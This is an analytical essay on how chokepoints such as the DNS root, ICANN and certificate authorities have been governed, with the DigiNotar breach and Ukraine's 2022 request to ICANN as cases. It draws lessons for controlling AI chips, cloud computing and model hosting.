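# What the governance of internet chokepoints teaches about controlling AI chips, cloud computing and model hosting

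## What a chokepoint is, and where the internet and AI have them

A chokepoint is a point in a system that most users must pass through and that one or a few organisations control. The word comes from geography, where it means a strait or a canal, but writers on trade and security also apply it to payment networks, factories and computer systems. Two of the internet's chokepoints are the root of the domain name system (DNS), the master list on which every website name depends, and the certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' identities. Those in artificial intelligence (AI) include the handful of firms that make the processors large models need, the few cloud companies that rent those processors out, and the small number of websites that host models for anyone to download. Governments have argued over the internet's chokepoints since the 1990s, and they now try to use AI's chokepoints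 to control the technology, most visibly through US limits on chip sales to China.

A chokepoint's holder is the organisation that operates it and can grant or refuse passage. A government may have legal authority over the holder without operating the chokepoint itself, and the two can want different things.

### One web visit and one AI model

When someone types www.example.com into a browser, the browser first has to turn the name into a number, because computers find each other by numeric address. It sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks up names for users and usually belongs to their internet provider or to a company such as Google or Cloudflare. A resolver with nothing in its memory starts at the root, where a server directs it to the machines that handle names ending in .com. Verisign, an American company, runs those machines. They direct the resolver to the servers chosen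 by the owner of example.com, and these servers return the address. ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates the root, and almost every resolver in the world starts from the same root.

An address does not prove who is answering, so the website presents a certificate. In this digital document, a certificate authority attests that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular name. The browser accepts the certificate only if its signature traces back to an authority in the root store, the list of trusted authorities that comes with the browser or operating system. Control of this step rests with the certificate authority and, above it, the team at Google, Apple, Microsoft or Mozilla that maintains the list. Users can edit the list, but almost none do.

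An AI model takes a longer and more physical route to its user. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* traces the first part. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them, using machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. Memory chips come mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Cloud providers operate most of the data centres that house the finished hardware, and AI developers rent time there to train their models.

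Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access over a network, so the developer also holds a chokepoint. Others publish them as open weights, most often on Hugging Face, an American company that hosts a public library of models. Users can then download a copy or pay to use one running in a data centre, where they again depend on a cloud provider. Once a copy is on a private machine, nobody in the chain controls the user's access to it any longer.

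Some of these steps are stronger chokepoints than others. Users can switch resolvers in a settings menu, so a resolver is a weak chokepoint at best. Wood (2026), in *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power*, warns against applying the term to every constraint. A shortage of skilled workers, for example, can hold back a whole industry, but there is no single point at which someone could cut off the supply. Anderson and Fishman (2025), in *Chokepoints*, emphasize substitutes. For Edward Fishman, a former US sanctions official, a chokepoint is a part of the world economy that one state dominates and that has very few replacements. Oil shows how precisely the term has to be applied. The oil market as a whole has no single point of control because so many countries sell oil, yet about a fifth of the world's oil consumption passed through the Strait of Hormuz in 2023.

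### Why governments work through the holders

Governments run very few of these points. Clark (2012), in *Control point analysis*, observes that laws, public purchasing and research funding shape the internet only indirectly, by influencing the actors who shape it directly. The practical problem is to find out who those actors are, what control they actually have, and how others can influence them.

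Legal scholars worked on the general problem before the web existed. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for wrongs that they neither commit nor profit from but could prevent. Kraakman had in mind accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire illegal immigrants. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applies Kraakman's test to the internet. Under this test, requiring gatekeepers to prevent misconduct makes sense if four conditions hold: the misconduct is serious and no practicable penalty deters the wrongdoers; gatekeepers have too little incentive to stop it themselves; gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them; and the law can get gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

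Music and film piracy easily meets the first condition. In 1997 the United States made it a crime to share copyrighted works online even without profit, but according to Zittrain, copying did not fall back to its earlier level. The strategy failed on the third condition. Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software, lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but the ruling made no practical difference to the use of such software because the newest versions had no central service that a court could shut down.

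Two American defamation cases exposed a problem with the fourth condition, which is that fewer companies will act as gatekeepers if screening content exposes them to liability. In 1991 the online service CompuServe escaped liability for a newsletter in its library because the court believed that it could not screen what users uploaded. In 1995 another court held that its competitor Prodigy could be liable as a publisher because it did screen its message boards. That court acknowledged that Prodigy might now prefer to screen less.

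Gatekeepers' legal duties also vary. Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who report misconduct, from bouncers, who turn away customers on simple grounds, and chaperones, who follow a client's affairs closely over time. A chip seller that checks buyers against a government list acts as a bouncer. A cloud provider that has to judge what a customer is training would be a chaperone, a more intrusive and much more expensive job. Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties, since a gatekeeper with new duties becomes harder for everyone else to deal with.

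Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, finds this approach too narrow for the internet because it treats the people subject to gatekeepers as possible wrongdoers and pays little attention to their rights, while the private firms acting as gatekeepers are not accountable to the public as an official would be. This criticism is persuasive for the chokepoints discussed here, since ICANN and the browser makers sometimes punish misconduct but had power over everyone's use of the web before anyone misbehaved.

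### Watching what passes, and refusing passage

Kraakman's theory concerns a government and its own citizens. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, ask what a state can do to other countries when the world's traffic runs through points on its territory. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over the others in it.

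Chokepoints form because a few hubs in an international network end up with most of the connections. Newcomers tend to connect where most others already are, a service gains value with each user who joins, and the members at the centre learn more than those at the edge. Connections could in theory be spread evenly, and many people expected the internet to develop that way. Businesses build hubs to save money, and states later discover other uses for them.

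Their main case is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system that a single New York bank was developing. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank that left would have had few others to exchange payment instructions with.

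A state that can command such a hub gains two powers. The first is to watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe everyone. In 1992 an international anti-money-laundering body asked SWIFT for access to its records, and SWIFT declined, comparing itself to a telephone company. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas. SWIFT kept a copy of its records in Virginia, which made the subpoenas much harder to refuse, and for years it secretly supplied data on payments between third countries.

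The second power is to deny passage, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. Early in 2012, a US Senate committee adopted language that threatened SWIFT with sanctions, the European Union banned messaging services for listed Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. Iran's foreign minister later made lifting sanctions a condition of any nuclear agreement. Fishman compares this with the embargo on Iraq in the 1990s, which needed a multinational fleet in the Persian Gulf for thirteen years. A Treasury official can now do comparable damage with a signature, because American law requires banks to enforce the sanctions.

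Farrell and Newman argue that to have these powers, a state needs both jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions (laws, agencies and a willingness to use them) that can turn jurisdiction into orders, so the hub's location alone is not enough. If the hubs are in several countries, those countries have to cooperate. Farrell and Newman use the internet as a contrasting case. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that American agencies had collected enormous amounts of data from telecommunications and web companies, but the United States did not cut other countries off.

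The argument is persuasive about the mechanism but less so about its limits. Farrell and Newman call their two cases a plausibility probe, which is fair. They give two reasons for American restraint online: the government lacked the legal tools, and successive administrations thought an open internet served American interests. Either reason would have been enough, so the case cannot show which one mattered. SWIFT's conduct in 2018 also fits the theory awkwardly. The United States had left the nuclear agreement and wanted Iranian banks off the network again. The European Union, where SWIFT is based, objected, but SWIFT removed key Iranian institutions. The holder of a chokepoint may give way to the government that can hurt it most, wherever the holder is based.

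The United States is not the only country with these powers. Farrell and Newman write in a later Foreign Affairs essay, *The Weaponized World Economy*, that other states have acquired chokepoints of their own. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, a summary in Programmable Mutter, Farrell cites an American secretary of state's complaint that China had cornered the market in rare earths, metals that many industries need. The AI supply chain already crosses several borders, with ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan and Nvidia in the United States.

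### Two reasons to depend on a chokepoint

People may tolerate a chokepoint because they want one shared system. A website name is useful because it leads to the same place for everybody. Someone could set up a second root and run it well, but the first people to move to it would gain very little unless everyone else moved too.

Users may also depend on a chokepoint because it has no substitute. TSMC buys from ASML because nobody else sells a machine that can do the work. If another company offered an equally good one, TSMC could switch whatever other chip makers did. Farrell and Newman draw much the same distinction between power that comes from a network's structure and an older kind of trade dependence, where one country needs a good from another and has no second supplier.

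A buyer can depend on a chokepoint for both reasons. Nvidia's processors are hard to match as hardware, but the OECD also describes Nvidia's programming software, CUDA, as essentially the industry standard. A buyer may therefore stay with Nvidia partly because everyone else's code runs on CUDA. We can use the cases to test whether the reason for depending on a chokepoint changes how well anyone can govern it.

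### How control goes wrong

Chokepoints fail the people who rely on them, or the governments that regulate through them, in four ways.

- Capture: a government, company or faction gains control of a chokepoint, or of its rules, and uses it for its own ends. The US Treasury turned SWIFT's payment records into a source of intelligence.
- Compromise: an intruder or a failure makes a chokepoint do what its holder did not intend. In 2011 intruders at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar obtained false certificates for Google's sites.
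- Fragmentation: a shared system splits because some users build their own version or receive one from their government. China shut out the largest American web platforms and developed domestic ones.
- Leakage: a restricted activity continues by a route that the chokepoint does not cover. File-sharing carried on after Grokster lost in court.

Capture is the hardest of these to identify, because it depends on whose goals count as legitimate. Many Europeans protested when they learned of the SWIFT programme, but the European Commission later judged it a valuable tool against terrorism. The dominant coalition in EU politics quietly accepted it so long as the Americans shared what they found.

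Fear of capture can also cause fragmentation. Komaitis (2026) argues in *Internet Protocols, Power and the Rebirth of the Border* that states store data at home and build national clouds because of what the United States could do with its position, even where it has done nothing. This seems right up to a point, but one of Komaitis's main examples, the rush to keep data at home after Snowden's disclosures, followed actual surveillance. Farrell and Newman expect states to stay in a network only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and each use of a chokepoint against someone leads others to expect greater drawbacks.

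Five questions bring these risks out in any particular case:

1. Who holds the point? The answer may be several organisations, as with a certificate authority and the browser makers above it.
2. Who can compel the holder? Headquarters matter, and so do foreign offices, data centres and customers that another government can threaten.
3. How does anyone notice a breach? SWIFT's users did not know for years that the Treasury was reading their records.
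4. What does leaving cost, and does the cost fall if others leave at the same time?
5. What gets around the point, and how many people can use that route?

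## The DNS root: who controls the internet's master list of names

The DNS root is a text file of about two megabytes that lists some 1,400 top-level domains, such as .com and .ru, and the addresses of the servers that handle each one. It does not list individual websites. *ICANN and Antitrust* (Froomkin and Lemley, 2001) describes the file as a chokepoint because whoever controls it decides which top-level domains almost everyone can reach, and who gets the potentially lucrative job of running them. The paper identifies another chokepoint one level down, since every top-level domain has a single registry, the organisation that keeps its master list of names. The difference matters to a government with a particular target, because a registry can delete one website's name, while a deletion from the root removes a whole domain such as .ru, including every school, hospital and newspaper that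 uses it.

The internet's designers chose a hierarchy because a single list of machines was becoming too hard to maintain. *The problem of future users* describes how, in 1973, Elizabeth Feinler was keeping a hand-written directory of sites on the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, whose information centre she ran. In the design that Paul Mockapetris published ten years later, all delegation starts at the root, and each server has authority over its whole domain until it delegates part of it to another server.

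### From a request to a published file

Suppose the organisation that runs .ke, Kenya's domain, wants to replace one of its servers. The change goes through five steps.

1. The organisation sends a request to the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), a record-keeping office that an affiliate of ICANN runs.
2. IANA's staff test whether the new server answers correctly and ask the domain's registered contacts to confirm the request. If the request would hand .ke to a different organisation, they also look for evidence that people in Kenya support the transfer.
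3. IANA sends the approved change to Verisign, which maintains the root file under a contract with ICANN. Verisign runs its own technical checks, enters the change and signs a new edition of the file, normally twice a day.
4. Twelve organisations, the root server operators, copy the new edition onto their servers.
5. Resolvers pick up the change when they next ask a root server about .ke. Many will not ask at once, because a resolver can reuse an earlier answer for up to two days.

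Until 2016 the US Commerce Department also had to authorize each change before Verisign made it.

The twelve operators run thirteen root server identities, lettered A to M. Verisign runs two of them, and the other operators include universities, NASA, the US military, the Swedish company Netnod and ICANN itself. Each identity is a large group of machines that share one address, and the network sends each query to a nearby machine. Hans Petter Holen, who heads the European operator RIPE NCC, put the total at more than 2,000 machines during a public session transcribed in ICANN's *Presenting the Functional Model for Root Server System Governance* (2026). Brad Verd, who led the session, pointed out that no outside body governs the operators. They cooperate and obey the laws of their own countries.

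Control of the root is divided among ICANN, which decides what should be in the file, Verisign, which produces it, and the operators, who distribute it. No treaty binds them. CircleID's *The Public Interest and the Root* describes the arrangement as a private-law one, based on contracts, memoranda and company policies.

### The key that signs the root

Since 2010 the root file has carried digital signatures, called DNSSEC, so that a resolver can detect a forged entry wherever its copy of the file came from. Verisign signs the file's contents with a working key that it changes every three months. ICANN holds the root key and uses it only to sign Verisign's working keys. Resolvers that check signatures keep a copy of the public half of the root key and trace every signature back to it.

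ICANN keeps the private half inside tamper-resistant machines at two secure sites, in California and Virginia. Four times a year, staff and witnesses gather at one of the sites for a signing ceremony. Verisign supplies the working keys it will use in the coming quarter, and the machine signs them. ICANN's staff cannot start the machine without at least three of seven volunteers from the wider internet community, who hold the physical keys to boxes containing the smart cards that activate it. ICANN streams the ceremony online and publishes the records.

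These precautions make it very hard for anyone to sign something in secret. They would do less to stop ICANN from openly misusing the key, although the volunteers could refuse to turn up.

Replacing the root key is delicate because the copies sit in resolvers that ICANN does not run. Once the new key takes over, a resolver that checks signatures but has only the old key will reject every answer, and names will stop working for its users. ICANN scheduled the first replacement for October 2017. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) recounts that some resolvers had recently begun to report which keys they trusted, and that the reports were confusing. Some listed keys that the root had never used, while others alternated between showing the new key and omitting it, perhaps because several resolvers were sharing one address. ICANN and Verisign postponed the replacement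 for a year, contacted the operators and software developers who had missed the change, and replaced the key in October 2018 with only a few disruptions.

ICANN had planned to replace the root key every three years, but the pandemic interrupted the key ceremonies. It then had to retire a key generated in 2023 because the manufacturer was ending support for the machines that protected it. ICANN generated the next key in 2024 and published its public half in January 2025. Most resolvers adopt a new key automatically once it has appeared, properly signed, for 30 days, which gives ICANN time to react if a thief tries to introduce a false one. About 500 days after publication, more than 95% of the resolvers that send reports trusted the new key. ICANN began signing with it on 11 October 2026, and its *Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) reports no sign of widespread disruption.

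According to Wessels and Arends, about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still hold the original key from 2010, which ICANN revoked in 2019. ICANN can publish a key, but the people who run resolvers decide which keys their machines accept.

### How the United States acquired the root and gave it up

The US government came to control the root more or less by accident. Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California, coordinated the naming system informally, funded by the military and later by the National Science Foundation. By 1997 domain names had become a business, and Network Solutions, which Verisign later bought, had a government-granted monopoly on selling names in .com, .org and .net. Froomkin and Lemley list several groups that were unhappy with this arrangement. Would-be competitors wanted a share of the sales. Postel proposed hundreds of new top-level domains, but trademark owners objected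 because speculators were already registering their brands to sell them back. The European Union disliked depending on an American-controlled system.

In January 1998 Postel asked eight root server operators to copy the file from a machine at the University of Southern California rather than from Network Solutions. They did, which showed how informal the arrangements still were. Users noticed nothing because the contents were the same. The White House's internet adviser, Ira Magaziner, objected, and Postel reversed the change within days, calling it a test.

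That June, a task force under Magaziner published a policy statement, the White Paper, proposing that a private corporation take over. It described the body the government would like to deal with but did not order anyone to create it, and a group of volunteers founded ICANN in California. Milton Mueller, a public policy professor at Georgia Tech who took part in these debates, describes what followed in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*. Postel had picked ICANN's first board members somewhat secretly, and many people asked who would hold them to account. The Commerce Department told ICANN to create a membership that would help elect the board. ICANN delayed for three years and reduced the number of elected seats. When voters chose some of its critics, the rest of the board shut them out of decisions, and ICANN later abolished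 the elections.

ICANN used the root to make rules that went well beyond keeping names unique. It required companies that sold names to accept its arbitration procedure for trademark disputes. A lawyer hired by a group of those companies had written much of that procedure, so industry capture was a concern from ICANN's earliest years. Companies that applied to run new top-level domains had to show that they would not help rival roots. Froomkin and Lemley argued that if ICANN was an arm of the government, it owed people due process, which it was probably not giving them. If it was private, as both ICANN and the government maintained, they argued that antitrust law applied to it and to the companies that lobbied it.

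The Commerce Department, which held ICANN's contract, had influence too. In 2005 ICANN was negotiating a contract for .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography, when the department wrote to pass on complaints and ask for a delay. The board rejected .xxx in 2007. An independent panel found against ICANN in 2010, and the board approved the domain in 2011. Other governments had also objected, so the episode does not prove that the US government dictated the outcome.

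Mueller traces the end of American oversight to a conference of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, in late 2012. Other governments there attacked the United States for praising private governance while keeping a special role for itself. Edward Snowden's disclosures followed a few months later. Mueller acknowledges that the surveillance programmes had nothing to do with ICANN, but they made American control of anything on the internet harder to defend. The Obama administration agreed to give up its oversight if ICANN first reformed itself. Four US states sued to stop the transfer, a federal judge refused to intervene, and the government's contract expired on 1 October 2016.

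The reforms gave legal powers to five groups within ICANN, which represent country domains, other top-level domains, the registries that distribute numeric addresses, governments and ordinary users. Acting together as the Empowered Community, they can reject ICANN's budget, veto changes to its ordinary bylaws, and remove individual directors or the whole board. ICANN cannot change its most important bylaws without their consent. Anyone harmed when ICANN breaks its bylaws can also go to an independent panel, whose decisions now bind ICANN. Mueller, who is not a neutral judge because he had wanted this outcome for years, calls it a complete overhaul. The reforms do answer the old complaint that nobody could discipline the board. But all of these powers operate inside ICANN, so they protect it from its own directors much better than from a government.

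### Ukraine asks ICANN to remove Russia

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN in a letter to revoke, permanently or temporarily, the domains .ru, .рф (the Cyrillic equivalent) and .su (a leftover from the Soviet Union). He also asked it to help revoke the certificates of websites in those domains, and to shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. He was sending a separate request to RIPE NCC, which runs a root server and distributes numeric internet addresses, to take back the addresses held by its Russian members.

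Fedorov argued that Russian propaganda websites had helped make the war's atrocities possible and that Russian attacks on Ukrainian networks were stopping people from communicating. He said cutting off the domains would push users towards reliable information elsewhere.

Göran Marby, ICANN's chief executive, refused Ukraine's request on 2 March. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine's request to cut Russia off*, Marby wrote that ICANN has no authority to impose sanctions and that its mission does not include punishing anyone, whatever the provocation. He wrote that ICANN's rules do not let it disconnect a country's domain on its own initiative, and that acting on one country's request about another's domain would do severe and lasting harm to the naming system's usefulness and to people's trust in it. Independent operators run the root servers, and other companies issue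 the certificates. internetnews.me's *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (2022) quotes Marby as saying that ICANN's work on country domains is mostly "validating requests that come from authorized parties within the respective country or territory". RIPE NCC's board also declared itself neutral.

This reply was partly about what ICANN is allowed to do and partly about what it is able to do. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask* suggests that Ukraine had misunderstood the extent of ICANN's powers. That is fair for certificates, which ICANN could not revoke, but less fair for root servers. The four Russian machines that Fedorov listed all had the address of the L root server, which ICANN runs. ICANN could have withdrawn them, but with very little effect, because Russian queries would have gone to machines elsewhere.

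Removing .ru was also technically possible, because ICANN could have told Verisign to leave it out of the next edition of the file. The Independent's *Russia to remain on internet as authorities refuse Ukraine's demand* quotes Marby as saying that no one actor can control the internet or shut it down. That is true of the whole internet, but it does not rule out removing one domain. ICANN kept .ru because of its rules and its own judgment, and a different board might decide otherwise.

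Readers of Domain Name Wire, a trade publication, argued about whether the refusal was right. One accused Marby of hiding behind legal language from before the invasion. Another asked what would have happened if Iraq had requested America's removal in 2003. Andrew Allemann, who runs the site, thought that agreeing would hasten the internet's division into separate networks. Marby had also argued that Russians needed outside sources of information, but deleting .ru would not have stopped anyone in Russia from reading a foreign site in .com.

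The likely effects are a stronger argument against Ukraine's request. Russian internet providers could have restored .ru manually on their own resolvers, so domestic propaganda would have continued. People abroad would have lost access to Russian sites, including sites run by opponents of the war. ICANN would also have shown every other government that the root could be used as a weapon.

Other responses were possible without changing the root. Teelucksingh (2022), *UA asking ICANN to introduce sanctions targeting Russian Federation's access*, reproduces a message from Oksana Prykhodko in Kyiv, who complained that Ukraine's networks had received no real support from ICANN or RIPE NCC. Murphy (2022) reports that several companies selling domain names cut back their Russian business. Murphy also describes an open letter from 36 technology policy veterans, including current and former ICANN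 directors, proposing a list of sanctioned domain names and addresses that networks could block. Such a list could target a military or propaganda site without blocking the rest of .ru.

### Could a government still capture the root?

The United States, unlike Ukraine, has legal power over ICANN. ICANN is a Californian corporation, Verisign is based in Virginia, and nine of the twelve root server operators are American. ICANN must obey US sanctions law and has needed Treasury licences to deal with some countries. Victims of terrorism who had won damages against Iran asked American courts to let them take .ir as payment, but a federal appeals court refused in 2016, largely because of the harm to third parties. Farrell and Newman argued that to use a hub as a weapon, a state needs jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions that can give the orders. The 2016 transition removed a contract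 and a routine approval step but left ICANN under US jurisdiction.

A dispute in 2026 revived the old argument. Verd (2026) delivered a plan to ICANN's board for a council to oversee the root server operators. A working group had approved the plan by consensus on 18 February. The council would have 24 voting members, 12 from the operators and 12 from the registries of top-level domains. It would have no authority until a third phase, after its members had agreed on rules. It could then add or remove operators.

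Michael Palage, an intellectual property lawyer with 25 years' involvement in ICANN, attacked the plan in a CircleID article, *ICANN's Ultimate Demise?*. Three of the thirteen root server identities belong to US agencies: E to NASA, G to the Defense Department and H to the Army Research Laboratory. Palage called these servers critical national infrastructure and thought it "tone-deaf" to let a committee under a Californian corporation revoke the military's role. Palage, who considers ICANN already captured, warned its board that President Trump might respond with an executive order reclaiming the IANA functions.

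Mueller replied beneath the article that the root servers are global infrastructure and that the American share is left over from the internet's early history. Mueller added that the military's servers are among the worst performers, so reducing the US share by one or two would do no harm. The limit of thirteen root servers, Mueller said, came from the size of early network packets and no longer applies. More importantly, China, India and Russia want root servers of their own, and Mueller argued that Washington strengthens their case if it treats its servers as national property.

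Palage was right about where the plan leads but overstated how soon it would get there. Verd told the March session that the report sets out no process for removing an operator, and that the council would have to write one, probably with contracts and performance standards. The stakes are also lower than either side implies. An agency that runs a root server has no say over what is in the file, so if the United States lost a server, it would lose prestige and the ability to see some of the traffic, but no control over names.

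The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which oversees the development of technical standards, has almost the opposite worry. In 2025 it warned that parts of the plan might prove unworkable. In October 2026 it raised harsher objections, reported in Domain Brief's *Das IAB stellt sich gegen das geplante Aufsichtsmodell für die Root-Server*. The board objected that the operators, with half the votes, could avoid accountability while gaining funding and a virtual guarantee of survival, and that Verisign could have a say twice, as an operator and as the registry for .com. It asked for seats for governments, users and others, an independent appeals body, and funding settled before the council starts work. Netnod (2025), itself an operator, had likewise urged ICANN not to put off questions about the council's legal form and jurisdiction.

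ICANN's board has neither adopted nor rejected the plan. It took no action at its March meeting in Mumbai. CircleID's *ICANN Board to Review New gTLD Round Milestones, Root Server Governance* reported on 13 October that directors would look at timelines and possible safeguards at a workshop in Bali. They were still deliberating later that month.

### Ignoring a bad root file

The plan's principles deny operators any authority to publish an altered root, but Palage doubted that the Trump administration would respect this during a military operation. If all three US agencies deleted an enemy's domain from the copies of the root on their own servers, resolvers that check signatures would detect the false answer and ask another root server. Many resolvers do not check, so some of their users would lose access to the domain, but the ten other root server identities would still give the correct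 answer.

A bad file from ICANN and Verisign would be more dangerous, because its signatures would be valid. The remaining defence is that people can refuse to use it. Root server operators could keep serving the previous edition, as eight of them followed Postel rather than Network Solutions in 1998. But their own principles would conflict. The Root Server System Governance Working Group's *The Root Server System Governance Structure* (2026) says both that IANA is the source of root data and that operators must be independent, neutral and impartial. They would also have to decide quickly, because the signatures in an old edition expire within about two weeks, after which resolvers that check them would reject it.

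Resolver operators have more freedom, since they can keep a local copy of the root, add a missing domain by hand or trust a different key. Google and Cloudflare answer queries for so many people that their choice alone would limit the damage from a bad deletion, although both are American companies and the US government could pressure them too. Nobody has tested any of this in a real crisis. The root is safer from capture than its legal position suggests, but that safety depends on many organisations recognising an abuse and responding in the same way.

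The need to act together also explains why rival roots have failed. AlterNIC offered its own top-level domains in the 1990s, and New.net began selling names in endings such as .shop in 2001. Only people who had changed their settings, installed extra software or used a cooperating provider could reach these domains. Karl Auerbach, a former ICANN director, argues in the discussion under Palage's article that competing roots work well if they all carry the common domains with identical contents. David Conrad, another participant, replies that every attempt has failed.

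Both views can be right. A user who moves to a root with all the usual domains and a few extra ones loses nothing, but a business has little reason to buy a name that most of its customers cannot open. Without businesses, users have no reason to move. Two roots can also create the same domain. A rival root already had a .biz when ICANN created its own in 2001, so the same address could lead to different places. ICANN's rule against helping rivals may have made things harder for them, as Froomkin and Lemley suspected, but it bound only applicants for new domains. Millions of users and providers could have switched and did not. A government can overcome this lack of users within its borders by ordering every provider to switch at once, which makes Russia's own name system a more serious alternative than any commercial root has been.

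## DigiNotar and how browsers came to police certificate authorities

An attacker who forges a DNS answer, or controls the network between a user and a website, can send the user to a copy of the site and collect their password. Certificates protect users from this attack. In 2011 a break-in at DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority (CA), defeated this protection for Gmail users across Iran. Browser makers removed the company from their root stores, and within a month it was bankrupt.

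### How an authority vouches for a website

A website's operator first generates two linked keys, a private one that stays on the server and a public one that anybody may see. The operator then asks a certificate authority (CA) for a certificate, which lists the site's name, its public key, the issuing CA and the period for which it is valid. *How It Works* (2025) describes how Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that charges nothing, automates this process. Software on the web server requests a certificate for example.com, and the CA sets it a task that only someone who controls the name could complete, such as placing a random number on the site or in its DNS records. Once the CA confirms that the task is done, it signs the certificate. Some CAs also check the legal identity of the company behind a site, but browsers now show visitors little sign of the difference.

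When a visitor connects, the browser compares the name and dates in the certificate with the site's name and today's date. The server proves that it holds the private key by signing some fresh data. The browser then follows the signatures to its root store, usually through one or two intermediate certificates. A CA keeps its root key offline and uses it to sign the intermediate certificates. It then uses the intermediate certificates' keys to sign the certificates of individual websites.

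In 2011 none of these checks established whether the website had chosen that CA. Arnbak (2012), in *Certificate Authority Collapse*, sums up the problem as "any CA can vouch for any domain name", and cites a survey that counted more than 650 CAs in 54 jurisdictions. In the DNS, an intruder at the .nl registry could redirect .nl names but not google.com. An intruder at a Dutch CA, however, could produce a certificate for google.com that browsers everywhere would accept, even if Google bought its own certificates from a more careful CA.

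### The break-in

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture among Dutch notaries. By 2011 it belonged to VASCO, an American security company, and website certificates were a tiny part of its business. VASCO's *DigiNotar reports security incident* (2011) put revenue from these certificates at less than €100,000 for the first half of the year. DigiNotar also issued certificates for Dutch government services and for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones.

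*Black Tulip*, the security company Fox-IT's report on its investigation (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), is the fullest account and dates the first intrusion to 17 June 2011. On 1 July the intruder reached the part of the network that held the CA servers, tried to create a certificate the next day and succeeded on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, after staff repaired an automatic test that compared issued certificates with office records. It revoked the false certificates it could find, hired a security firm and believed by the end of the month that the trouble was over. It did not tell the browser makers or the Dutch government.

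That firm had found two compromised CA servers, according to Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011). Fox-IT found that the intruder had taken over all eight. It identified 531 rogue certificates, in the names of Facebook, Skype, Twitter, the CIA, Mossad and others, and said the list was incomplete. DigiNotar had kept its logs on the same servers, and the intruder had deleted or altered some of the records. Suspicious entries could therefore be evidence of misuse, but their absence could not rule it out. The intruder may even have been able to make certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. Since nobody could reliably tell DigiNotar's genuine certificates from the rogue ones, the only safe course was to reject them all.

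The July clean-up missed one rogue certificate, which was valid for all of Google's sites. From 4 August someone used it on a huge scale in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attackers most likely fed forged DNS answers to Iranian resolvers. The forged answers would have sent Gmail users to an impostor's server, where the certificate made the connection look genuine. The attack therefore needed weaknesses in both DNS and the certificate system.

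Fox-IT could estimate the number of victims because many browsers had checked with a DigiNotar server that the certificate was still valid. The checks came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Most of a sample of the other addresses belonged to relay services that hide a user's location. The count is rough because several people can share an address and some older browsers did not make the check. The server reported the certificate as valid because, under the standard of the time, it gave that response for any unknown serial number.

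Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. The intruder left a signature also found after a March 2011 break-in connected with Comodo, a much larger CA, and several traces led to addresses in Iran. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports that the press suspected the Iranian government, while a hacker who gave his age as 21 claimed responsibility for both break-ins. Fox-IT's evidence suggests that the intruder was in Iran but does not settle whether the intruder worked for the state.

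Luck played a large part in the discovery. On 28 August an Iranian user asked on a Google help forum why Chrome would not open Gmail. Chrome included a short list of the CAs that could sign certificates for Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. In a browser without such a list, the user would have seen nothing unusual.

### Removing DigiNotar

Microsoft and Mozilla began removing DigiNotar's roots within a day or two. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons. DigiNotar had kept quiet for six weeks, although some of the false certificates were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. Nobody knew how many false certificates there were, and attackers were using them. In March, intruders had obtained nine false certificates through Comodo's Italian partners, but Mozilla kept Comodo in its root store because Comodo had reported the problem immediately and contained it.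 Several commenters on Mozilla's post thought Comodo had got off lightly, and one defended the leniency partly by pointing to Comodo's size. The two companies had behaved very differently, but the episode cannot show whether Mozilla would have removed a CA as large as Comodo for behaving like DigiNotar.

Deleting DigiNotar's roots was not enough, because other CAs had signed some of its certificates and a browser could still follow a chain from a false certificate to a root that it trusted. According to a Mozilla security advisory (2011), Firefox therefore had to reject DigiNotar's certificates explicitly. Microsoft's *More on DigiNotar Certificates, and September Bulletins* (2011) lists further certificates that Windows had to block, including some that Entrust and GTE had signed.

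The Dutch government first asked for an exemption. Its security team believed that DigiNotar issued government certificates through a separate process that the intruder had not reached, and Mozilla agreed to keep trusting them. Fox-IT then found that the intruder had also reached the server used for those certificates. The government withdrew its assurance at a press conference in the middle of the night, took over the company's operations, and began replacing certificates. It also asked Microsoft for time. Forstrom (2011), in *More on Microsoft’s response to the DigiNotar compromise*, announced that the Windows update protecting users from DigiNotar certificates would be released worldwide, but that automatic installation would start a week later in the Netherlands, whose government relied most on DigiNotar. Users there could install it themselves sooner.

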